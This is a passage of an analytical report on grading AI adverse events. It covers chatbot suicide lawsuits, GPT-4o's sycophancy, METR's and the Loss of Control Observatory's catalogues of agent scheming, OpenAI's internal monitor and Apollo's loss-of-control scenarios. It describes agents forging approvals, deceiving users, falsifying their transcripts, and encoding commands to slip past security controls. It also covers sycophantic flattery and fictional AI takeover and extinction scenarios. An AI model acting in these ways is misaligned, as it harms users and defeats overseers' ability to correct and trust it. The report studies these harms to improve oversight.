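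In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support SB 53's basic approach of trusting companies to manage their risks while giving the government some means of checking their claims. This approach comes from the 2025 California report that recommended an adverse event reporting system. They call the law a critical first step and say that one of California's remaining tasks is to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

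Because New York and Illinois share California's definition, three legislatures would have to amend their laws to correct it. Arnold and Llerena would instead give state agencies limited authority to revise the list of reportable events as the technology changes. This would be faster and would let a state remove categories that no longer produce useful information. But companies could not rely on the definition staying the same from year to year, and incident counts from before and after a revision would not be comparable.

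## Deaths linked to chatbots

The July intrusion left a detailed record of what the agents did and injured nobody. Each of the lawsuits below concerns a death, but the families and the companies disagree about whether the chatbot contributed to it, and it is debatable whether the chatbot's conduct was misaligned.

Most of the public evidence comes from the families, who choose which messages to quote, and the companies, which choose which facts about the dead person to emphasise. The accounts of chatbots' replies below are therefore allegations unless a company has confirmed them.

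### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI companions. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the suit claims that the boy became obsessed with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025).

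The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. The judge rejected that defence at an early stage in May 2025 and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The free-speech argument is about liability and would apply equally to a chatbot that had done exactly what its makers wanted, so it does not help determine whether this one was misaligned or whether it contributed to the death.

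The case ended without an answer to either question. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The agreement covers Character.AI, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies also agreed "in principle" to settle other similar suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so an assessor should not treat a settlement as a finding about cause.

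Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represents them, alleges that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" him in planning his death. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents claim that OpenAI designed the product defectively and failed to warn of its dangers. According to the parents' count, reported by Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

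OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It argues that Adam misused the product, because its terms forbid users from asking for advice about self-harm. It also claims that he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company counted more than 100 times when the chatbot directed him to crisis services or trusted people. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the family quoted the chats selectively. It submitted the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

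Both sides' counts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and then give a disastrous answer, so the totals mean little without the order and content of the messages.

In February 2026, a California court coordinated Raine with eleven other cases against OpenAI (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs' motion discussed eight of them, five of which involved deaths, of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). More suits followed, including eight that state attorneys general announced on one day in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). As of 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families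 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has admitted that one version of ChatGPT behaved in ways the company did not intend. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

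The cause was a change in training. OpenAI trains the model by scoring its replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

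For example, a user might write that he is going to resign tonight after an argument with his manager. One reply could suggest that he wait until morning, and another could praise his courage.

| Reply | Main score | User-feedback score | Total if feedback has 20% of the weight | Total if feedback has 50% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests waiting | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Praises him | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

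Once feedback has more than a third of the weight, training favours the flattering reply, although that reply still gets a lower main score and nobody at the company decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

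This is fairly good evidence of misaligned conduct, even on the narrow reading. Training rewarded the model for winning users' approval, and it got better at doing so against their interests, which OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage. A more capable model would probably have flattered users more effectively.

But the update cannot have contributed to Adam Raine's death, because he died two weeks before its release. It is relevant to his case only as evidence of what GPT-4o's training could produce. OpenAI acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and The Decoder reports that one of its developers called the model "insufficiently aligned".

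### A chatbot that worked as designed

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, argues almost the opposite. Thubron quotes him as saying that Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". On this view, OpenAI is at fault for what it chose to build and which safeguards it left out. The Raines point out that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and allege that it chose not to use that technology for conversations about self-harm.

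A later suit extends this argument. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that GPT-4o guided her off her medication and urged her to hide this from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers rely on OpenAI's rulebook. The rulebook treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule that users cannot override, but gives lower authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. If a user pressed for such advice and the model gave it, the model may have been following OpenAI's rules as written.

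The court may never have to decide what objective the model had learned. The families can win by showing that the design was defective, and OpenAI can win by showing that the user was at fault or that the chatbot did not cause the harm. People compiling a register of AI adverse events therefore cannot rely on a verdict to establish misalignment.

Behaviour caused by a design fault can still be misaligned, as the faulty rewards behind the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Evidence that OpenAI wanted the replies would count against misalignment, but OpenAI says it trains its models to direct people in distress towards help. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it concedes that in rare cases a model may not behave as intended. If the Raine transcripts match the allegations, the replies that encouraged suicide were misaligned on the broad reading.

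The narrow reading is harder to apply because one plausible explanation involves no wrong objective. Safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI describes long conversations as particularly challenging, and in a 2026 account of its safeguards it calls recognising danger that emerges only over time a difficult, long-term challenge. A model that loses track of earlier warning signs is making a mistake, whereas one that agrees with a suicidal user because training rewarded agreement is pursuing the wrong goal. Both could write the same sentence, so investigators would need to run controlled tests on the original model to tell them apart.

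Under the test proposed earlier, OpenAI's claim of misuse depends on whether a person supplied the harmful aim. If someone already intends to die and the chatbot only answers their question, that arguably counts as misuse, although the safeguards have still failed. But many suicidal people are ambivalent, and a reply that strengthens their wish to die supplies part of the aim. One transcript could contain both kinds of reply, so an assessor should classify each reply rather than the whole conversation.

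The case for misalignment is probably weaker in Garcia. If the companion chatbot stayed in a role its makers had designed, it may have behaved as they intended, however dangerous the role was for a 14-year-old. It would then count as misaligned only if the assessor judged it against society's wishes.

### How many users are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Using a total of 800 million weekly users, The Decoder calculated that about 1.2 million people show signs of potential suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the groups would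 overstate the total.

OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. It also accepts some false alarms in order to catch more real cases, and when a condition is rare, these can distort an estimate badly. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 users really express suicidal intent. A detector finds nine of them and wrongly flags six of the other 9,990. It has flagged 15 users, or 0.15%, when the true share is 0.10%, and 40% of the people it flagged were false alarms. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account does not give its detector's error rates.)

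Judging which replies were bad is also hard. When clinicians rated the model's responses for OpenAI, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, reviewers would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the kappa statistic would be only about 0.42 to 0.54.

These estimates describe how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but they cannot show whether it makes anyone suicidal. To detect an effect, researchers would need the same measure for similar people who do not use a chatbot.

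### Deaths expected without any effect

Some users of any product this popular will die by suicide, whatever the product does. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and about 1.2 billion is a reasonable round figure for late 2026. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, roughly 9 for every 100,000 people in the world. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate and the chatbot had no effect on them, the expected number of deaths each week would be

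$$1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{52} \approx 2{,}100$$

Many of these people would probably have mentioned their suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, as others confide in a diary or a friend. A death that follows a conversation about suicide is therefore not surprising in itself.

The true figure could be well above or below 2,100. Suicide rates differ greatly between countries, and ChatGPT's users are not spread evenly across them. The rate in the United States is well above the world average. Users also tend to be younger than the general population, and in much of the world old people have the highest rates. People in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour, while some of the most severely ill may not use one at all. If the users' rate were half the world average, about 1,000 would die by suicide each week, and if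 it were 50% above the average, about 3,100 would.

Even a large effect would be hard to detect against this background. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 5%, it would cause about 100 extra deaths a week, or more than 5,000 a year. If it lowered the rate by 5%, it would prevent as many. Prevented deaths do not lead to lawsuits, and a few dozen lawsuits over deaths that did occur cannot show which possibility is closer to the truth.

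However, the calculation does not rule out a chatbot's role in any particular death. Thousands of users would have died anyway, but this does not prove that Adam Raine would have.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Transcripts are the best evidence about an individual death, although they cannot show what was happening in the rest of the person's life. They can show whether the person already had a plan, whether the plan changed after a reply, and whether a reply discouraged the person when they were about to ask for help.

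Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say that police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named prolonged philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. They also allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died. If an independent investigation confirmed these claims, explanations other than the chatbot would be less likely than in a case with a long history of suicidal thoughts. But this is the family's account of what the police found, and depression in teenagers often goes undiagnosed.

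The same conversations can also raise separate questions about what they caused. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss his estate's suit because her estate was already suing in a state court. The judge refused in April 2026, reasoning that whether the chatbot caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Encouraging paranoia about a relative could contribute to a killing without contributing to the suicide that followed.

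Researchers need comparison groups to measure how chatbots affect users in general. Comparing heavy users with light users would be misleading, because unhappy people may use chatbots more. In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 participants to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so the loneliness could have come first. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

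In a second trial, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of mental illness and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell more in the chatbot group. This is stronger evidence about cause because participants were assigned at random, but Therabot is specialised and closely supervised, and may have little in common with ChatGPT at its most agreeable. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harmful replies covers ordinary chatbots, but not the effects of those replies.

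None of this research measures suicide. At the world average rate, a trial would need about 260,000 people in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the suicide rate. It would also be unethical to give people a chatbot to test whether it causes suicide.

Model updates offer a way around this problem, because they change the chatbot for many people at once. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, however, lasted only four days, which was too short to be much use. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the world average suicide rate, about 500 of them would have died by suicide in any four days. Chance alone could move that number by 9% in either direction, so a 5% increase caused by the update could have gone undetected, even with a perfect list of which users had died.

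OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, which allows a much longer comparison. If deaths fell among people who had relied on it, with no similar fall among other users, that would be evidence that the model had been dangerous. So would a fall in deaths after the October 2025 update to GPT-5, which OpenAI estimates cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Either study would require linking OpenAI's records to death registers, with strong privacy protections. Releasing a safety update to a randomly chosen half of users a few weeks early would give a fairer comparison, because the groups would not differ in any other way. Researchers could then count emergencies, which are more common than deaths.

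### When the cause is only "possible"

On the public evidence, the link between ChatGPT and Adam Raine's death is best graded "possible" on the scale drug assessors use. The timing fits, but his earlier suicidal thoughts, if OpenAI describes them accurately, are another plausible explanation. The grade would rise to "probable" if the full transcripts made that explanation unlikely, for example by showing that he had been turning away from suicide until the chatbot's replies drew him back to it. There could be a link even though he made the final decision himself, just as the EU's definition accepts that an AI system can cause harm indirectly through a doctor's decision.

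If a death has a "possible" link to a chatbot and the chatbot's conduct also appears to have been misaligned, a register should list the death as a suspected AI adverse event and leave it out of the confirmed total. Doubt about the cause should not lower the severity, which is still one death. If a register held 30 deaths, five with a "probable" link and 25 with a "possible" one, its editors could report five probable events and 25 suspected ones. They should also grade each death in a case separately, since Adams's death might deserve a different grade from her son's.

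Discarding the "possible" cases would waste evidence, because 25 deaths after similar replies from the same model might justify an investigation when one death alone would not. But counting them as confirmed would add coincidental deaths to the total, and there would be more of these as the chatbot gained users.

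## Grading misaligned conduct without counting damage

Some researchers record what an AI system did against people's wishes and grade the conduct itself, whether it led to a death, some lost time or no harm. The lawsuits over chatbots, by contrast, all start from a death and work back to what the chatbot contributed. Grading conduct doesn't require waiting for an injury or proving what caused it, but the researchers must decide what counts as misconduct and what makes one case worse than another.

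### Overreach and deception

The June 2026 copy of METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR grades each case on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. An agent that uses a password its user had put off limits, and openly reports doing so, has overreached without deceiving anyone. Inventing results for an assigned task is deception with little overreach.

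Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They run from staying within the bounds of the task, through getting past routine security or monitoring, to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then gives each case a finer score inside the tier. The overreach score depends on how much difficulty a person would have had in doing what the agent did, and the deception score on how difficult the deception would have been to uncover reliably. Neither step counts damage, so an agent that defeated a company's monitoring to win a game of chess would outrank one that carelessly wiped a database it had permission to edit.

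Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it. But in the July intrusion a few weeks later, some agents falsified entries in their own transcripts.

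The 44 cases are not a representative sample. METR took 18 from its own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Its tests had produced more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and it kept those that looked most interesting in a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more cases because it publishes more, so the catalogue can't show which company's agents behave worst. The grader is also an Anthropic model, and seven of the cases concern that model.

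METR warns that the public accounts often contain too little information to grade well. It also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

### Searching social media for scheming

The Loss of Control Observatory collects many more cases and gets them from users. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research group, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory looks for scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals, and for related conduct that may be misaligned or covert but not both. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) explain how they searched the social network X for such cases from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

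| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collect posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Have a cheap language model discard posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Have Claude Opus 4.6 score the rest from 0 to 9, and keep those that score at least 5 | 895 posts |
| Merge posts about the same incident | 698 incidents |

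The score from 0 to 9 mainly measures the strength of the evidence rather than severity. An unsupported claim gets a 2 at most. A 5 requires a clear screenshot or transcript of conduct that looks more like scheming than an ordinary error. Scores of 7 and above also require conduct that is strategic or notably covert. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

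A separate score, from 0 to 6, rates the harm, and the two scores can differ widely. The only incident to reach 8 for misalignment involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular software library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In another incident, Claude Code ran one command that deleted a company's production systems, including two and a half years of student work. That incident must have scored below 8 for misalignment.

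To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their weighted kappa was 0.70, far higher than the 0.31 that MIT's reviewers achieved on severity, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus. The task may have been easier, because the researchers had picked some posts they thought showed scheming and others they thought did not. The experts and the model also saw only the posts, so they could have agreed on a score for a faked screenshot.

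Shaffer Shane and colleagues made some mistakes when merging posts into incidents. They counted five posts about the coding company Replit as five separate incidents, although their own notes describe one post as a round-up and two as later reports of events already on the list. Correcting this would barely change the total, but they manually checked only groups of three or more posts, so they may have missed similar mistakes.

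Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 at the start of the study to 319 at the end. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in talk about scheming does not explain the rise. Growing use might explain it, since OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and several more capable models came out during those months, but the researchers had no figures for how much people used them.

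The people who post are also unusual, because X attracts technology professionals. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. If a hospital's AI system ignored an instruction, a nurse might not recognise the problem, or confidentiality might prevent her from posting a screenshot. The true number of incidents is therefore almost certainly higher, by an unknown amount.

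The OECD monitor filed the Observatory's July 2026 report of more than 300 cases as a single incident. According to Eastern Eye, that was nearly twice the June count, and the total for the year so far was more than 1,600. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) treats July as a record, but the study had already found 319 cases in the month to 12 March. Unless the July figure was well above 300 or the Observatory had changed its method, July was roughly level with the March peak and June was far below it. The count has risen since October, but not steadily.

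### Counting effects and ignoring intentions

Both collections rely on judgements about what an agent knew or was trying to hide. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, avoid these judgements. They say an agent has lost control if, at some step $t$ of its work,

$$a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset$$

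and no safeguard interrupts the change. Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment, $a_t$ is the agent's action, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}$ is the set of actions its operator has authorised, and $\Delta$ is the observable change that results. An agent that writes "I should delete the logs" and then leaves them alone does not meet the definition. Neither does one that tries to delete them and fails.

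Ying and colleagues applied the definition only in a simulated environment, where five models did ordinary jobs such as handling refunds. In one job, the agent had to prepare to reverse a faulty software release and then wait for the release owner's approval. Agents on long jobs often work from a summary of their earlier work, because the full history takes up too much space. The agents reversed the release without approval in all 25 runs when the summary left out the need for approval, and in none when the summary included it. Across ten jobs of this kind, the agents crossed a boundary in 62% of runs if the summary omitted the rules and in none if they could see the original rules.

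An agent that cannot see a rule cannot knowingly break it, and its objective may be exactly what the operator wanted. On the narrow reading of misalignment, most of these runs were probably mistakes caused by a bad summary. An earlier experiment with six other jobs gives better evidence of misaligned conduct. Agents in that experiment could see the rules and had an opportunity to break them, and did so in 28 of 300 runs (about 9%). The definition treats these violations the same as those by agents that could not see the rules.

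Its advantage is that two assessors should reach the same answer. In the simulation, a program decided each case from a record of what had changed. A language model judged 500 of the runs without seeing the program's decisions and agreed with all of them. This test was easy because the judge had a written policy on what each agent was allowed to do. A real operator may have given the agent only a vague instruction. An assessor then has to work out what the operator meant, which reopens the argument about intentions, although the operator is a person who can answer questions.

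### One episode under three methods

Suppose a museum uses an AI agent to tidy its archive of scanned photographs. The agent must not delete anything without the curator's approval. It decides that 4,000 scans are duplicates, writes an approval message in the curator's style and deletes them. The next morning, the curator notices the deletion and restores the scans from a backup within an hour. Eastern Eye reports that real agents have imitated their users' writing to give themselves permission.

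The table shows how each method would probably treat this episode and three variations if METR learns of the case and the curator posts a clear screenshot on X.

| What the agent does | METR | The Observatory | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges the approval and deletes the scans | Overreach and deception | About 7 for evidence, 2 for harm | Loss of control |
| Forges the approval, but the archive software rejects it | Deception, with less overreach | About 6 or 7 for evidence, 0 or 1 for harm | Not counted |
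| Works from a summary that omits the rule, deletes the scans and reports it | Not included | Below 5, as an ordinary error | Loss of control |
| Deletes nothing, but claims to have checked scans it never opened | Deception | About 5 for evidence, 0 or 1 for harm | Not counted |

The effect-based definition excludes the rejected forgery, a near miss in which the agent did the same thing as in the original episode and only the museum's software was different. When the rule is missing from the summary, METR and the Observatory do not count 4,000 real deletions, because the agent did not know it was doing anything wrong. Someone studying misaligned conduct would want to know about both forgeries. The museum mainly wants to keep its photographs, so it would also need to know about the faulty summary.

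The table also assumes that the evidence is shared. If the curator described the episode without a screenshot, her post would score zero under the Observatory's instructions. METR might never hear about the episode.

### Levels of severity at OpenAI

Developers can avoid this problem with their own agents because they have the complete transcripts. *we should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a LessWrong post, proposed that developers monitor AI use inside their companies as well as by customers. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by the Substack writer miclchen, reports that OpenAI published an account of the system in March 2026. A language model reads each agent's messages, actions and written reasoning within 30 minutes of a session ending, then sorts suspicious cases by type and severity for staff to review.

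The highest severity level is intended for coherent scheming. In five months and tens of millions of OpenAI agent runs, no real conversation reached it. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the agents. The most common problems, each in less than 1% of traffic, included deception and getting around restrictions. After an "access denied" error, one agent split its commands into pieces and encoded them to get past the security controls. OpenAI found no sign that its agents had motives beyond the task they were doing.

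On this scale, an agent that misled its overseers for a week to pursue its own goal would rank at the top even if it broke nothing. The museum's agent would probably rank lower, because it forged the approval to finish its assigned job. This ranking makes sense for a company worried about losing the ability to correct its models, but a customer whose files have disappeared would probably prefer a different one.

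The absence of top-level alerts is only modestly reassuring. The monitor caught every case that employees had reported independently, but OpenAI says it cannot confidently estimate how many others it misses. The absence of alerts also didn't rule out serious incidents elsewhere in the company. Four months after OpenAI published its account, its agents broke into Hugging Face during hacking evaluations.

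Other scales depend on where the conduct happened. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines warning level 1 as signs of trouble that have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The museum's forgery could therefore justify raising the level from 1 to 2, although the same forgery in a laboratory might not.

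### Whether conduct predicts harm

These scales are useful mainly because misconduct is much more common than serious harm. An assessor who accepted only confirmed AI adverse events would have had very few to study last winter, but the Observatory found hundreds of incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare this to aviation, where investigators use near misses to find dangers before a crash. They also argue that damage depends on what an agent can access as well as how it behaves. Most agents now work with code and files, which people can often restore. A forged approval would be far more dangerous if the agent controlled drug doses in a hospital.

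The July intrusion gives this argument some support because it followed weeks of warning signs at OpenAI. But this is one case, and people looked for the warning signs after they knew the outcome. Agents often cheat and exceed their instructions without breaking into another company. To know how well such conduct predicts something worse, one would also have to count the times when nothing followed.

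The Observatory's data also contain evidence against a strong link between scheming and damage. In three of the most damaging incidents, Google's Antigravity coding tool erased a user's entire drive, an Amazon tool caused a 13-hour outage, and an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund gave a stranger about $270,000. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limited ability may explain harms like these better than scheming does. Antigravity's user had asked it to clear a cache, and it ran the delete command on the wrong location. The stranger had manipulated the cryptocurrency agent. If most of the damage comes from incompetence, more capable agents could cause less damage even as the number of deceptive agents rises.

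Intent is also hard to infer from a transcript, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its actions. The presence or absence of a line like "I should conceal this from the user" therefore does not establish whether the agent was scheming. The Observatory instructs the grader to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, which reduces false alarms but probably discards some real cases.

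Many of the cases are also trivial. Eastern Eye describes an OpenClaw agent that took another gym member off the waiting list for a popular morning class to get its user a place. The agent later apologised but could not put the other person back. This small injustice adds as much to the monthly total as the destruction of a company's production systems. Reporting the number of incidents at each level of harm would help, but it would not show whether an agent that removes someone from a waiting list is more likely than others to do something dangerous.

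Researchers could test this by measuring how often each of 20 agent products overreached or deceived its users, per thousand sessions, in the first half of a year. They could then check whether the products with the highest rates caused more damage in the second half, among customers who had given them similar access. Developers would have to release their session counts, and somebody independent would have to measure the damage without knowing the earlier scores. For now, the scores are most useful for choosing which cases to investigate, which is what Shaffer Shane and colleagues intended theirs for.

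## Degrees of loss of control, from contained harm to permanent loss

Scales that grade conduct can rank a forged approval highly even if a museum lost only an hour's work because of it. Other researchers grade events by how much damage they do and how hard they are to stop. They often call the worst events "loss of control", but the phrase has no agreed meaning. The Tencent study applies it to an agent that reversed a software release without approval, while other writers reserve it for the end of human civilisation.

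In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues compared definitions of loss of control from researchers, governments and legislators and found no consensus that a policymaker could use. Some definitions require an AI system more intelligent than people, and others only a sufficiently capable one. Some treat the loss as more or less permanent. Definitions from older industries did not help either. In car safety, loss of control can mean that a vehicle swerves off the driver's intended path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. The researchers therefore looked at scenarios that people write about AI and asked how bad the outcomes were.

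### Twelve scenarios and one estimate

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works for detailed accounts of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Of the scenarios they found, 40 met at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. They dropped those whose outcomes were too vague to price, which left 12. Four of these end in human extinction. The others are two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a theft of billions of dollars, an economic collapse, and an email assistant that slowly makes people distrust one another.

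Each scenario is placed on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Interrupting the harm includes stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping any harmful process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

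They used economic cost to measure both axes. Disasters that hurt more people usually cost more, and so do blackouts and recessions that last longer. But the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to cost persistence separately, so each one has the same dollar figure on both axes. The score is

$$100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

An event that costs $1 scores 0 and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points.

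Two boundaries divide the graph into three bands. The lower one is at about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which used $1 billion (before adjusting for inflation) as its threshold for a cyberattack on data. The upper one is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe, so their placement of this boundary is illustrative.

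| Band | What it covers | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that is easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which nobody can ever contain, such as human extinction | 4 |

The bands depend on the outcome, not on what the system was aiming for. Stix and colleagues expect that either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control. In their war scenario, a military AI system misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, which provokes an arms race and repeated clashes. On the narrow reading of misalignment, this looks like a mistake, so the war would not count as an AI adverse event, regardless of the number of deaths.

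### An unwanted purchase, a paralysed country and extinction

Because none of the 12 scenarios falls in the deviation band, Stix and colleagues illustrate it with real events. In one, a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites, to find the cheapest option for a purchase. The agent bought it, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying. The user lost some money. Cancelling the order might have recovered it, and removing the payment details would have prevented another purchase.

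In CyberChain Reaction, a bounded scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, organisations across the United States adopt an AI system that protects their computers. By 2027 it is part of government, banking, health care and transport. In 2028 it starts to pursue perfect security. It treats slow human decisions as a risk and locks administrators out of their own systems, then treats attempts to shut it down as attacks. Work at hospitals and ports slows severely. The people hurt would presumably include patients whose treatment is delayed and workers whose wages stop.

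Operators eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI system persists in backups and in the software built into hardware, so recovery is slow and the country needs foreign aid. Preventing this would have been far easier if the product had never had the power to revoke an administrator's access. Stix and colleagues recommend such limits, giving a system only the permissions its task requires.

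In a strict loss-of-control scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI system comes to treat the remaining humans as an impediment. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. Because no one is left to intervene afterward, any useful intervention has to happen before the attack.

### Why it matters whether an event ends

Suppose two AI agents each corrupt the patient records of a hospital group, and each causes $10 million of damage on the first day. An engineer revokes the first agent's access that evening and the damage stops. The second agent has copied itself to other servers, and it corrupts the records again whenever staff restore them. After 30 days at the same rate, the damage has reached $300 million, and the agent may still be running. Grading only severity on the first evening would have given both events the same score.

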